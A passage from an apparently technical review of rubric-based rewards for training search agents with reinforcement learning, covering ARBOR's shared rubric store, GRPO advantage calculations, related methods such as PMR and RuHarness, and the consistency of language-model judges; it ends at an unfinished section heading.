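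Xie, Huang and colleagues propose three measures that can expose vague or redundant criteria, using pairs in which the better response is known. Coverage is the share of pairs in which the criterion favours one response. Precision is the share of those pairs in which it favours the better one. Contribution is how much the whole rubric's accuracy falls when the criterion is removed. For example, if a criterion favours one response in 80 of 100 pairs and is right in 44, its coverage is 80% but its precision is only 55%, little better than guessing. Contribution can mislead when two criteria are near-duplicates, because each can appear useless while the other remains. A developer can avoid losing both by removing one and measuring again before removing the second.

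## Building and updating a shared rubric store during training

Liu and colleagues' ARBOR method keeps a store of at most six rubrics and replaces them during training so that the shared criteria do not go out of date. Each rubric is a single criterion that describes what strong and weak attempts do. The agents are Qwen3 models with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters that answer multi-step questions using Google Search. An outside model, Qwen3-Plus, writes and applies the rubrics.

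The criteria concern how the agent searched, but ARBOR scores whole trajectories, so it can't credit D's good searches separately from its misread date.

### Drafting criteria from a contrast

The agent attempts each question eight times. The program grades each answer by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1, and selects the attempts with the highest, second-highest and lowest scores. Qwen3-Plus compares the top attempt with the other two and drafts one to three criteria about how their searching differed. Liu and colleagues instruct the model not to write criteria that check the answer, because F1 already does that. If all eight attempts are right or all are wrong, the program skips drafting.

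When several attempts share the highest F1, the program takes the shortest, even if it was a lucky guess. In the Tokarev group, A and B both have an F1 of 1, so the program uses A, the lucky guess, as the example of good work. The paper's formula then makes B, the best of the rest, an example of weaker work. The appendix suggests that the weaker examples must have a lower F1, in which case the shortest failure, C, fills both roles. Qwen3-Plus would then compare a right guess with a wrong one, which gives it no information about how to search. Its instructions offer some protection by warning against rewarding an agent for answering too soon.

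### Which drafts enter the store

Qwen3-Plus tests a draft rubric by using it to compare pairs of attempts from the same group. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and each attempt's score is the average of its results. The program keeps the draft if the scores have a variance of at least 0.05 and a correlation with F1 of at least 0. With four attempts, scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 meet the variance threshold at 0.125, while scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 miss it at about 0.03.

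A correlation threshold of zero is lenient, since a draft criterion whose scores were unrelated to correctness would pass about half the time. But a higher threshold could remove the criteria that add most to the outcome reward. Suppose a draft criterion checks whether the agent had evidence before it answered, so that B and D score 1 while A and C score 0. One answer in each pair was right, so the correlation with F1 is exactly 0 and the draft just meets the threshold. If guessing had worked better than research in this group, the program would have rejected the draft. ARBOR will therefore have difficulty correcting a bad habit that usually produces right answers.

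The test also uses the same attempts that Qwen3-Plus read when it wrote the draft. Other methods test revisions on separate data. *SkillCoach* (2026), which revises rubrics for how agents use skills, compares each revision with the current rubric on held-out trajectories before accepting it. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) revises a single judging rubric after the judge makes mistakes, and keeps the new version only if it agrees with known labels on a separate pool at least as well as the best earlier version. ARBOR could similarly test each draft on another question's attempts, but this would require more judging.

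### Merging eight drafts

Once eight drafts have passed, Qwen3-Plus reads them alongside the current store and writes one or two general rubrics, or none if the store already covers the drafts. The program discards a new rubric if it is too close in meaning to an existing one (sentence-embedding similarity above 0.9). It then clears the drafts.

Liu and colleagues print three drafts from different questions that went into one merge:

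| Draft | What a strong attempt does |
|---|---|
| Query Precision via Canonical Entity Anchoring | Uses the target's standard name in its first search, not a vague description of its role |
| Entity Disambiguation Before Attribute Search | Confirms which person the question means before looking up details such as a date of death |
| Precision-First Entity Identification Before Attribute Verification | Settles what the target is in its early searches, then looks up its properties |

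The result was a rubric called "Precise Entity-Attribute Targeting with Canonical Framing", which ARBOR used to score 101 groups, more than any other rubric. It suits the Tokarev question because the agent has to identify the university before it can look up the founding year. B and D would score high on it and the two guesses would score low, but it wouldn't catch D's mistake.

Merging can also blur a criterion. The first draft is mainly about how to word a search, and the other two are about the order of the work. An attempt can do one well and the other badly, but the judge must still give a single verdict.

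The program tests the drafts but not the merged rubric, whose wording is new. So a bad merge can affect the reward until the retirement rules remove it.

### Applying two rubrics at a time

ARBOR scores each group with two rubrics from the store. One is the rubric whose scores have correlated best with F1 so far. The other rotates among the next best, so that ARBOR keeps collecting evidence about them. ARBOR ignores a rubric's scores within a group if their variance is below 0.05.

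The program averages the remaining scores for each attempt and adds a small correction to the F1 reward:

$$R_i = F_{1,i} + 0.1\,\alpha_i\,(s_i - \bar{s})$$

Here $s_i$ is the attempt's average rubric score and $\bar{s}$ is the group's mean. The factor $\alpha_i$ is 1 for attempts above the mean and 0.25 for attempts below it, to avoid penalizing the low-scoring attempts too heavily. An attempt in an invalid format gets −1 and no correction.

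Suppose the rubric about having evidence is the only one in use for the Tokarev group, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation as usual:

| Trajectory | Rubric score | Correction | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (guessed right) | 0 | −0.0125 | 0.9875 | +0.94 |
| B (looked it up) | 1 | +0.05 | 1.05 | +1.06 |
| C (guessed wrong) | 0 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | −1.06 |
| D (misread the date) | 1 | +0.05 | 0.05 | −0.94 |

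The lucky guess drops from +1 to +0.94, so the rubric has little influence when the outcomes differ.

### When every answer is right

Now take four correct attempts with rubric scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. F1 is 1 for all of them, so only the corrections differ:

| Rubric score | Minus the mean | Correction | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.05 | +1.69 | +0.041 |
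| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.39 | −0.009 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.0125 | −0.91 | −0.022 |

With division by the standard deviation, the best attempt gets a stronger push than a right answer gets in an evenly split group. The weight of 0.1 has no effect here, because the attempts differ only in their corrections and the division cancels the weight. A weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages. The factor of 0.25 shrinks the negative correction, so the average correction is above zero. As a side effect, the two middling attempts get a negative advantage, although both are correct and neither has a negative correction.

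Whether this happened in ARBOR is uncertain. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO in slime, an open-source training framework. Standard GRPO includes the division, while a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains. slime has a switch for it, but slime's *Usage Guide* doesn't give the default, and the switch isn't among the settings that Liu and colleagues list. They call their optimiser simply GRPO, so division is the likelier reading. (slime's division uses one less than the group size, which would make the advantages about 1.47, −0.34, −0.34 and −0.79.)

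To keep the effect of the small weight small, a developer can leave out the division or normalise the two kinds of reward separately, as *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes for training with several rewards. If the developer then multiplied the normalised rubric part by 0.1, the best attempt's advantage would stay below 0.2.

### Retiring rubrics

ARBOR removes a rubric when its variance stays below 0.05 for more than five uses in a row, which suggests that the agent has either mastered the behaviour or always fails at it. It also removes a rubric if its correlation with F1 over all its uses falls below 0. When the store is full, a newly merged rubric replaces the one that has separated attempts least, if that rubric has been used enough to assess fairly.

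ARBOR reused criteria across questions, but no single rubric was the standard for most of a training run. A run had 60 steps of 32 questions each, or 1,920 groups. The most used rubric was used to score 101 groups, about 5%, and the next four were used for 84, 55, 54 and 54. A rubric that held one of the two places throughout would have been used for nearly all of them. These counts suggest faster turnover than Liu and colleagues' description of a small core of rubrics that "consistently drives process supervision".

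The top fifth of rubrics accounted for 44% of all uses. This isn't independent evidence of their quality, because ARBOR is designed to use rubrics more often when they correlate with F1.

### ARBOR's results

Liu and colleagues tested on four sets of multi-step questions. The table gives average accuracy as judged by Qwen3-Plus:

| Training signal | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (outcome only) | 55.6% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
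| DAPO (outcome only) | 56.1% | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| Per-query rubrics written from the reference answer | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.7% |
| ARBOR's drafts, each used for one group only | 58.6% | 58.5% | 60.1% |
| ARBOR | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.8% |

ARBOR beat GRPO by 4.0, 4.2 and 2.0 points in judged accuracy, but by only 1.8, 2.0 and 1.5 points in exact match with the reference answer. Liu and colleagues think the rubrics improved the meaning of the answers more than their wording. On one set, the 8-billion-parameter model's exact match fell from 64.8% to 64.2% while its judged accuracy rose from 71.1% to 75.3%.

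Qwen3-Plus had also supplied the training reward, so the agent might have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. To check this, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the same answers, and the gains were nearly as large, at 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points. A quirk of Qwen3-Plus is therefore unlikely to explain the gains, although both judges could be lenient in the same way.

The test sets are small, with 125 questions in one and 200 in each of the others. If exactly one of two agents is right on a fifth of the questions, the average difference between them has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The gains at the two smaller model sizes are a little over twice that, and the gain at 14 billion parameters is not much more than one standard error. Liu and colleagues averaged five evaluations of each trained model but report no repeated training runs, and scores could vary more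 between training runs than between evaluations. ARBOR led at all three sizes, which is some reassurance, though all three comparisons use the same questions.

Liu and colleagues also tried four weights for the rubric score. All four beat GRPO, with 0.1 the best. Merging after 4, 8 or 16 drafts also beat GRPO, but waiting for 32 lowered accuracy. They attribute the drop to rubrics that lag behind the agent. It could also come from the store staying empty for longer at the start, when the agent trains on F1 alone. They didn't test a store that never retires anything, so the benefit of retirement is unknown.

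### Do the extra reward differences help?

ARBOR's main purpose is to get a signal from groups whose attempts all earn the same outcome reward. Liu and colleagues counted these groups before and after adding the rubric scores:

| Share of all groups | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 26.9% → 22.2% | 23.5% → 16.2% | 30.1% → 23.9% |
| All wrong | 14.7% → 6.0% | 14.3% → 5.6% | 14.3% → 6.6% |
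| Same partial score | 2.9% → 2.2% | 2.9% → 1.6% | 3.5% → 2.0% |
| Total with identical rewards | 44.5% → 30.4% | 40.7% → 23.4% | 48.0% → 32.5% |

ARBOR helped least in groups where every attempt was correct, which are the groups where a developer would most want to distinguish research from lucky guessing. Between 69% and 83% of these groups still had identical rewards with ARBOR. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rubrics suit these groups less well because most came from comparing successes with failures.

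A difference in rewards also doesn't guarantee a useful update. Adding random numbers to the rewards would leave no group with identical rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale that noise up to full-sized advantages. Even random rewards improved the policy in the DRACO experiments. A good control for ARBOR would shuffle the rubric scores among the attempts in each unanimous group. The share of groups with identical rewards would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would show what the judgements contribute.

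The comparison with DAPO doesn't settle the matter either, because keeping the unanimous groups is not the only way ARBOR differs from DAPO. ARBOR also adds rubric scores to mixed groups and uses an outside model throughout.

### What the memory adds

ARBOR scored 1.0, 2.6 and 2.7 points higher than the version that uses each draft once, and 0.1, 1.3 and 1.4 points higher by exact match. Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from turning local observations into reusable criteria. At 4 billion parameters, however, using each draft once accounted for 3.0 of the 4.0 points gained over GRPO.

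The comparison also changes two things at once. Unanimous groups produce no drafts, so the single-use version apparently gives them no rubric scores, while the full method scores them with rubrics from earlier questions. The full method's lead could come from scoring these additional groups or from applying the same criteria to many questions. Training an agent with the shared store on mixed groups only would separate these two effects.

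The per-query rubrics followed *Rubrics as Rewards*, so a model wrote them without seeing any attempts. At 14 billion parameters, training with these rubrics scored 4.1 points lower than GRPO. Tian and colleagues also found that per-query rubrics did worse than outcome rewards on HotpotQA. Possible causes include contradictions between rubrics for different questions, which neither experiment measured, and writing the criteria without seeing any attempts.

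The set-up also made per-query rubrics look wasteful. Liu and colleagues trained on about 2,000 questions and sampled 1,920 groups, so most questions probably came up only once and their rubrics could not be reused.

### How much the prompts decide in advance

Before Qwen3-Plus drafts anything, Liu and colleagues give it a description of an ideal search agent, one that plans deliberately, searches precisely and efficiently, adapts to what it finds, answers confidently and finishes in the right format. In the prompts for both drafting and merging, they add that an agent should stop once it has enough evidence, but not before.

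The most used rubrics closely resemble this description. At least three of the top five, including the first, concern how precisely a search names its target and the property it needs. The second, "Evidence-Sufficiency-Guided Termination with Cross-Validated Convergence", is about when to stop. Qwen3-Plus is prompted to base each draft on differences it can see in the attempts, so the attempts may have determined which parts of the description mattered. But it's unclear how much ARBOR discovered and how much its developers wrote into the prompt.

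A direct test would turn the written description into six fixed rubrics and train an agent with them, using the same judge and weight as ARBOR. If that agent did as well as ARBOR's, the developer could skip drafting, merging and retiring rubrics. Earlier results with fixed criteria are mixed. ARCO's three criteria did poorly, but Zhang and colleagues did well with TRCA's checks.

ARBOR has also been tested only on multi-step questions with one search tool. The top rubric may describe this type of question more than good searching in general, because many of these questions require identifying an entity and then looking up a property.

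### Universal and per-user criteria

Sharing a criterion assumes it suits everyone. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where it may not. An agent keeps notes about a user over a long series of conversations and later uses them to answer a question. Overwriting an old preference helps with a user who often changes their mind, but it can lose important information about a user who rarely does. The agent's only reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

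PMR keeps a universal layer of criteria and a smaller layer for each user. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and writes universal criteria for failures that recur across users. It then adds criteria for a particular user only if that user needs more. If the same check appears for at least 40% of users, the program moves it to the universal layer. ARBOR generalises by rewriting eight drafts, whereas PMR generalises a check only after it has proved relevant to many users.

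The rubric never sets a reward in PMR. It only adjusts how the advantage $A$ of a successful trajectory falls on each token $t$:

$$\hat{A}_t = A\,\big[1 + 0.5\,g_t\,m_t\,(w_t - 1)\big]$$

A frozen copy of the model reads the rubric and then the agent's notes. If it assigns a token a higher probability than the agent did, the weight $w_t$ rises above 1, up to 1.28. The gate $g_t$ is 1 for such tokens and 0 for the rest. The factor $m_t$ ranges from 0 to 1 and is low for text the agent copied from its old notes. A token with $w_t = 1.2$ and $m_t = 0.9$ gets 9% more credit, and no token can get more than 14% extra. Training on failed trajectories uses ordinary GRPO, because Han and colleagues consider it easier to rank the useful parts of a success than to find the cause of a failure.

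The weight $w_t$ compares the frozen copy with the agent in training, so it mixes the rubric's effect with what the agent has learned since the copy was made. Comparing the frozen copy with and without the rubric would isolate the rubric's effect.

PMR also checks the rubric as a whole. In each round, the program correlates the rubric's average endorsement of each trajectory with the trajectory's advantage. If the correlation is below a threshold, the round reverts to plain GRPO. ARBOR removes individual rubrics that conflict with correctness but has no such fallback for the whole set. PMR does not help with unanimous groups, because it multiplies the advantage, which is 0 for those groups.

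### PMR's results

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, PMR scored 76.76% on PersonaMem, a test of remembering users' changing preferences, against 67.47% for the best competing method. The two scores may not come from the same test questions. The benchmark has 589 questions, which leaves 166 after the 423 used for training. Eight of the nine baseline scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 166, but PMR's score does not. It does correspond to 142 out of 185. Averaging over several runs could also produce such a score, but Han and colleagues don't mention averaging.

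They then removed parts of the method:

| Version | PersonaMem accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.76% |
| No per-user layer | 70.27% |
| No correlation check | 67.03% |
| No universal layer | 66.49% |
| No rubric weights (described as pure GRPO) | 62.16% |
| No movement of checks from users to the universal layer | 54.05% |

Both layers appear to help, and the universal layer helps more. The last row is hard to explain. Without sharing, the agent did 8 points worse than with no rubric weights, although the rubric can raise a token's credit by only 14% and the correlation check should turn off an uninformative rubric. Small changes in credit could have added up over training, but the gap could also be due to chance, since Han and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. The rows above it could be just as noisy.

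Han and colleagues ran a test that ARBOR lacks, in which they froze the rubric after it was first written. Accuracy improved only slightly and levelled off well below the full method's. This supports updating a rubric during training, though the same doubt about variation between runs applies.

### Later rubric stores

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, control more carefully what enters and leaves a store. Their system, RuHarness, uses criteria drawn from failed runs to improve the harness (the instructions, tools, memory and control code around a model) rather than to train the model itself. A judge that isn't shown the outcome marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable. New criteria must pass an initial check and a probation period before they can guide changes to the harness.

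If the failures behind a criterion stop appearing, RuHarness makes the criterion dormant and can reactivate it later. ARBOR deletes a mastered rubric, so if the agent starts failing in the same way again, Qwen3-Plus has to redraft the criterion. RuHarness also ranks criteria by a cautious estimate of their usefulness, the 20th percentile of the plausible values, so that a criterion that looks good after only a few runs doesn't immediately rank at the top. ARBOR could use the same kind of estimate in place of its raw correlations.

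On tasks not used to improve the harness, RuHarness averaged 53.7% with one model and 38.0% with another, compared with 49.2% and 32.7% for the best competing methods. These results suggest that updating rubrics can help, but they don't show that a store of updated rubrics would work as a training reward.

Other recent methods share only part of ARBOR's design. *RISED* (2026) builds a shared vocabulary of behaviours from recorded attempts and merges similar entries, much as ARBOR merges drafts, but uses the vocabulary to choose which attempts to train on. Criteria used this way only have to distinguish attempts consistently, not cover everything that makes an attempt good. *EvoRubrics* (2026) keeps no store and instead trains a model alongside the policy to write new rubrics for each query.

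No independent replication of ARBOR appears to be available. Liu and colleagues said they would release their code and models after peer review, which would let others check the division by the standard deviation and repeat the training runs.

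## Checking that judgements are consistent

Liu and colleagues' complaint that per-query rubrics are inconsistent could refer to several problems, which need separate tests. A judge might grade the same search differently on a second reading, or two judges might disagree about it. Two language models might write different rubrics for the same query. The same search might also be rewarded on one query and penalised on another.

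| Question | Test | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does a judge repeat its own verdict? | Give it the same attempts and rubric several times | Flip rate (the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one) or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Do different judges agree? | Give two judges the same attempts and rubric | Cohen's kappa |
| Do rubrics by different writers score alike? | Grade one group of attempts with several rubrics for the same query | Rank correlation within the group |
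| Does the same behaviour get the same score on different queries? | On many queries, compare attempts that differ only in that behaviour | Share of queries on which the behaviour lowers the score instead of raising it |

Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. It also works for more than two sets of verdicts.

### Offsets and opposed preferences

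Suppose the agent makes four attempts at the Tokarev question, and two of them include an extra search to confirm the founding year. The rubric counts that search as wasted. The judge is also lenient, adding 0.2 to every score. A second query is about the death toll of a battle, and its rubric rewards a confirming search.

| Attempts | Tokarev, without the 0.2 | Tokarev, with the 0.2 | Battle |
|---|---|---|---|
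| Two with a confirming search | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Two without | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Advantage with a confirming search** | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Advantage without** | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The extra 0.2 cancels within the group, but the opposed preferences remain.

An offset cancels only if it shifts every score in the group by the same amount. If scores are capped at 1, an offset can raise attempts that deserve 0.85 and 0.95 to the same score of 1, which erases the difference between them. An offset can also matter when a method compares scores across queries, as ARCO does when it subtracts an average over the whole batch.

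Rubrics for different queries can correctly favour opposite actions. Another search adds little once a university's official history has given its founding year, but it may help with a death toll, since historians often disagree about those. The agent reads the query, so it can learn to confirm death tolls and not founding years. Training suffers when rubrics conflict for reasons the agent can't learn from the query, such as when the rubric writer happens to mention redundancy in one rubric and thoroughness in the next.

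The ARBOR and ARCO experiments didn't measure whether this happened. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from training agents to use tools safely. It compared fixed weights with weights that a language model chose separately for each task. Fixed weights improved safety by 0.1 to 3.0 points across three models, and changed performance on ordinary tool use by −1.0 to +0.8 points. Varying the weights from task to task therefore did little harm. But weights change only how much a behaviour counts, not whether it counts for or against the agent.

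To test whether inconsistent rubrics harm training, one could train agents on the same queries with three versions of the rubrics. The first would have no criterion for confirming searches, the second would reward them on a random half of the queries and penalise them on the rest, and the third would reward them only where sources conflict. If agents did worse with the second version than with the first, inconsistency would be harmful. If they did best with the third, it would be a mistake to make every rubric agree.

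To find conflicting preferences in existing rubrics, a developer first has to recognise when criteria describe the same behaviour in different words. In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to link criteria from different queries to a shared list of capabilities, and they freeze these links before training. Criteria without a reliable match stay separate. The researchers use the list to find an agent's weaknesses in answering scientific questions, but a developer could also use it to find cases where one rubric rewards a behaviour that another penalises.

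### Whether a judge repeats itself

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most of the instability came from a minority of tasks. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes the test harder than ordinary evaluation but closer to late training, when an agent's attempts resemble each other. On average, 11 verdicts were needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

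Other measurements differ widely, even on the same benchmark. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench and found alphas between 0.265 and 0.563. The most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 across 16 judges on that benchmark. They turned off the judges' written reasoning and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1. Developers should therefore measure repeatability with the settings they will use in training.

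A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave identical scores more often than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model (97.3% against 92.3%), but agreed less with human ratings. On mathematics, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen. Taking the majority of several verdicts removes random variation but does not correct errors that the judge makes consistently.

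### Whether judges agree

Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.51. Both came from the same company, so judges from different companies might agree less. People don't agree perfectly either, and the initial kappa between human annotators in AgentProcessBench was 0.767.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human labels and warn that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They put the difference down to chance agreement of about one third, but the formula for kappa doesn't support this:

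$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.849 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.77$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A more likely explanation is that the 84.9% leaves out cases people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, much of the disagreement is about which responses are equally good.

A judge's performance on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, where they record correctness. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.271 to 0.875, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For training, the most relevant test is whether two judges prefer the same attempts within a group. The second judge in the ARBOR study confirmed that the agent's answers had improved, but it didn't check the judgements about searching that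 ARBOR used as rewards.

### Absolute grades and pairwise comparisons

A judge can grade each attempt on its own or compare attempts in pairs. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that absolute grades stop working as an agent improves, because they bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO then enlarges the remaining differences. If four equally good attempts get 0.86, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84 through noise alone, their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

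Zhang and colleagues describe one training query where regrading the same attempt changed its score about as much as scores differed across the group. The differences across the group include this grading noise, so if the noise is as large as the differences, hardly any of the spread reflects quality. But a single query doesn't show how common this is.

Comparisons can detect differences that a coarse scale hides, but they can also produce a winner when there is no real difference. Yagubyan's judges usually chose a consistent winner, although their average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate differences. But the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to show a real preference.

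A judge's scores often conflict with its comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's scores on a five-point scale disagreed with its comparisons for 23.3% of pairs. This figure includes pairs where the two responses had equal scores but one won the comparison, so some of the conflicts only reflect the coarseness of the scale. Using a finer scale and averaging the judge's possible scores, as Kwok and colleagues do, reduced the rate to 14.9%.

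### Position bias

In a comparison, a judge may favour whichever attempt comes first or second. Norman and colleagues measure this by showing every pair in both orders and calculating

$$\left|P(\text{first attempt wins}) - 0.5\right|$$

An unbiased judge scores 0 for position bias, and one that always picks the same position scores 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192, so it picked one position about 69% of the time. Yet Qwen's test-retest reliability was 0.992, because it repeated the same bias on every run.

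Swapping the order also changed more individual verdicts on harder material. The median judge changed its choice on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their choices less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 72% of tasks, but this figure is hard to interpret because each trial randomised the order of the responses. If "first" refers to position, the median flip rate of 4% would mean that the judge almost ignored the content of the responses. If it refers to one model's responses, the 72% is a preference for that model.

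### Ties and circular verdicts

When a judge changes its choice after the two attempts swap order, a common solution is to record a tie. Wang and colleagues instead add up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge gives attempt X a 60% chance of being better and attempt Y 30% when X comes first, then gives X 35% and Y 45% when Y comes first. The usual method records a tie, but the totals are 0.95 for X and 0.75 for Y, so Wang and colleagues' method favours X. Their method requires access to the judge's probabilities, and Norman and colleagues found that most providers don't expose them.

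Comparisons can also be intransitive, meaning that they don't fit any ranking, as when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Wang and colleagues found intransitive comparisons in 15.2% of the sets of four or five responses they tested. Adding up the probabilities or using a similar tie-breaker lowered this to 4.4%.

Most of the violations involved ties, where X ties with Y and Y ties with Z but X beats Z. These verdicts can be reasonable. If X, Y and Z deserve scores of 0.80, 0.73 and 0.66, and the judge can only detect differences of 0.10 or more, Y will tie with both X and Z, but X will beat Z. The 15.2% therefore overstates how often the judge's verdicts were contradictory.

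A true cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, does less damage when every attempt is compared with every other. Each of the three wins once and loses once, so they get equal scores. In a knockout tournament, the order of the matches decides which of them wins. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer intransitive verdicts with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Rewording the prompt seems to help less than using a stronger judge, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports only limited improvement from an earlier trial of six prompt templates.

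### How many comparisons to make

ArenaRL judges each pair of attempts in both orders, using a rubric that covers the agent's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer. The simplest tournament compares every attempt with every other. Another method needs fewer comparisons because it compares each attempt only with an anchor, which is the attempt the agent produces when it always picks its most probable next word. The main method uses those anchor comparisons to seed a knockout tournament, so that the strongest attempts don't eliminate each other early.

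| Method | Pairs compared for $N$ attempts | Judge calls for 8 attempts | Judge calls for 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One absolute grade each | – | 8 | 16 |
| Comparison with an anchor | $N-1$ | 14 | 30 |
| Seeded knockout | $2(N-1)$ | 28 | 60 |
| Every pair | $N(N-1)/2$ | 56 | 240 |

Zhang and colleagues report that the seeded knockout ranks attempts almost as accurately as comparing every pair, and that it trains better agents than GRPO with absolute grades. But with eight attempts, a knockout uses as many calls as grading each attempt three or four times. Averaging those grades would also reduce noise, so their average would be a fairer baseline than a single grade.

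### How RUBAS compares rubric writers

In RUBAS, GPT-5.1 writes a rubric for each task covering the agent's choice of tools, the information it passes to them, the safety of its response and its helpfulness. To test how much the scores depend on which model writes the rubric, Loye and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3.5-397B each write rubrics for 200 training tasks (100 harmful, 50 sensitive and 50 benign). People then revised GPT-5.1's rubrics to serve as a reference. A program checks almost all the criteria, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, so very little of the variation in scores comes from a judge.

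The agent made eight attempts at each task. For each rubric, Loye and colleagues averaged the eight scores, which run from −1 to 1, and measured how far that average was from the average under the human-revised rubric. The weighted error is the mean of these differences over all 200 tasks, because they weighted each of the three task types by its share of the sample. They also had GPT-5.1 write each rubric five times and measured the differences among the five versions.

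| Comparison | Benign | Sensitive | Harmful | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and human-revised | 0.1387 | 0.1860 | 0.0671 | 0.1147 |
| Gemini-3-Pro and human-revised | 0.1695 | 0.2038 | 0.0680 | 0.1273 |
| Qwen3.5-397B and human-revised | 0.1096 | 0.2466 | 0.0943 | 0.1362 |
| GPT-5.1 and its own repeats | 0.1655 | 0.1745 | 0.0701 | 0.1203 |

An error of 0.1147 is about 6% of the scale. GPT-5.1 had an advantage because the reference was an edited version of its own work, but its results differed from that reference about as much as they differed between repeated runs. The choice among these three writers therefore mattered little more than random variation between generations.

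The human-revised rubrics gave lower scores in most cases, mainly because people had tightened criteria that were too permissive. If the revisions lowered the score of every attempt at a task by the same amount, that drop would add to the error, but GRPO would cancel the drop out.

The measure can also miss differences that GRPO doesn't cancel. Suppose one rubric gives two attempts 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both rubrics average 0.5, so the error is zero, yet they would train the agent in opposite directions. A developer testing rubrics for GRPO should compare how they rank the attempts within each group.

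### Giving a rubric to another model

A useful rubric should help a model that didn't write it. *Rationale Matters* (Qiu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a training method called Proxy-GRM. The method trains a vision-language reward model, which takes an image, a question about it and two responses, then writes a rubric and picks the better response. A separate proxy model, which stays fixed during this training, gets the same inputs and the rubric. The rubric counts as transferable if the proxy picks the response that people preferred. The reward model receives +1 for each correct verdict, its own and the proxy's, and −1 for each wrong one.

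Adding the proxy's reward raised accuracy from 72.2% to 75.2% on VL-RewardBench and from 85.3% to 85.6% on Multimodal Reward Bench, and made no difference on a third benchmark. But when the proxy was an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the third benchmark fell from 82.9% to 76.5%.

Qiu and colleagues then gave the finished rubrics to three other evaluators. These are the results on VL-RewardBench:

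| Source of the rubric | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | UnifiedReward-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, without this training | 41.1% | 43.3% | 51.3% |
| Reward model trained without the proxy | 52.3% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| Reward model trained with the proxy | 54.1% | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training the reward model to reach correct verdicts, and the proxy added 0.4 to 2.0 points. A rubric can also make an evaluator worse. UnifiedReward-SFT scored 66.1% without a rubric and 63.6% with rubrics it wrote itself.

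This shows that a rubric can work for another evaluator, but not that it can work for another query, because the proxy judges the same two responses that the rubric's author saw. A rubric could pass the test by describing a detail that only the better response contains. The experiments cover reward models for images and text, not agents. Testing an agent's shared rubric this way would require attempts at queries that the rubric's author hadn't seen.

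### An audit for a small team

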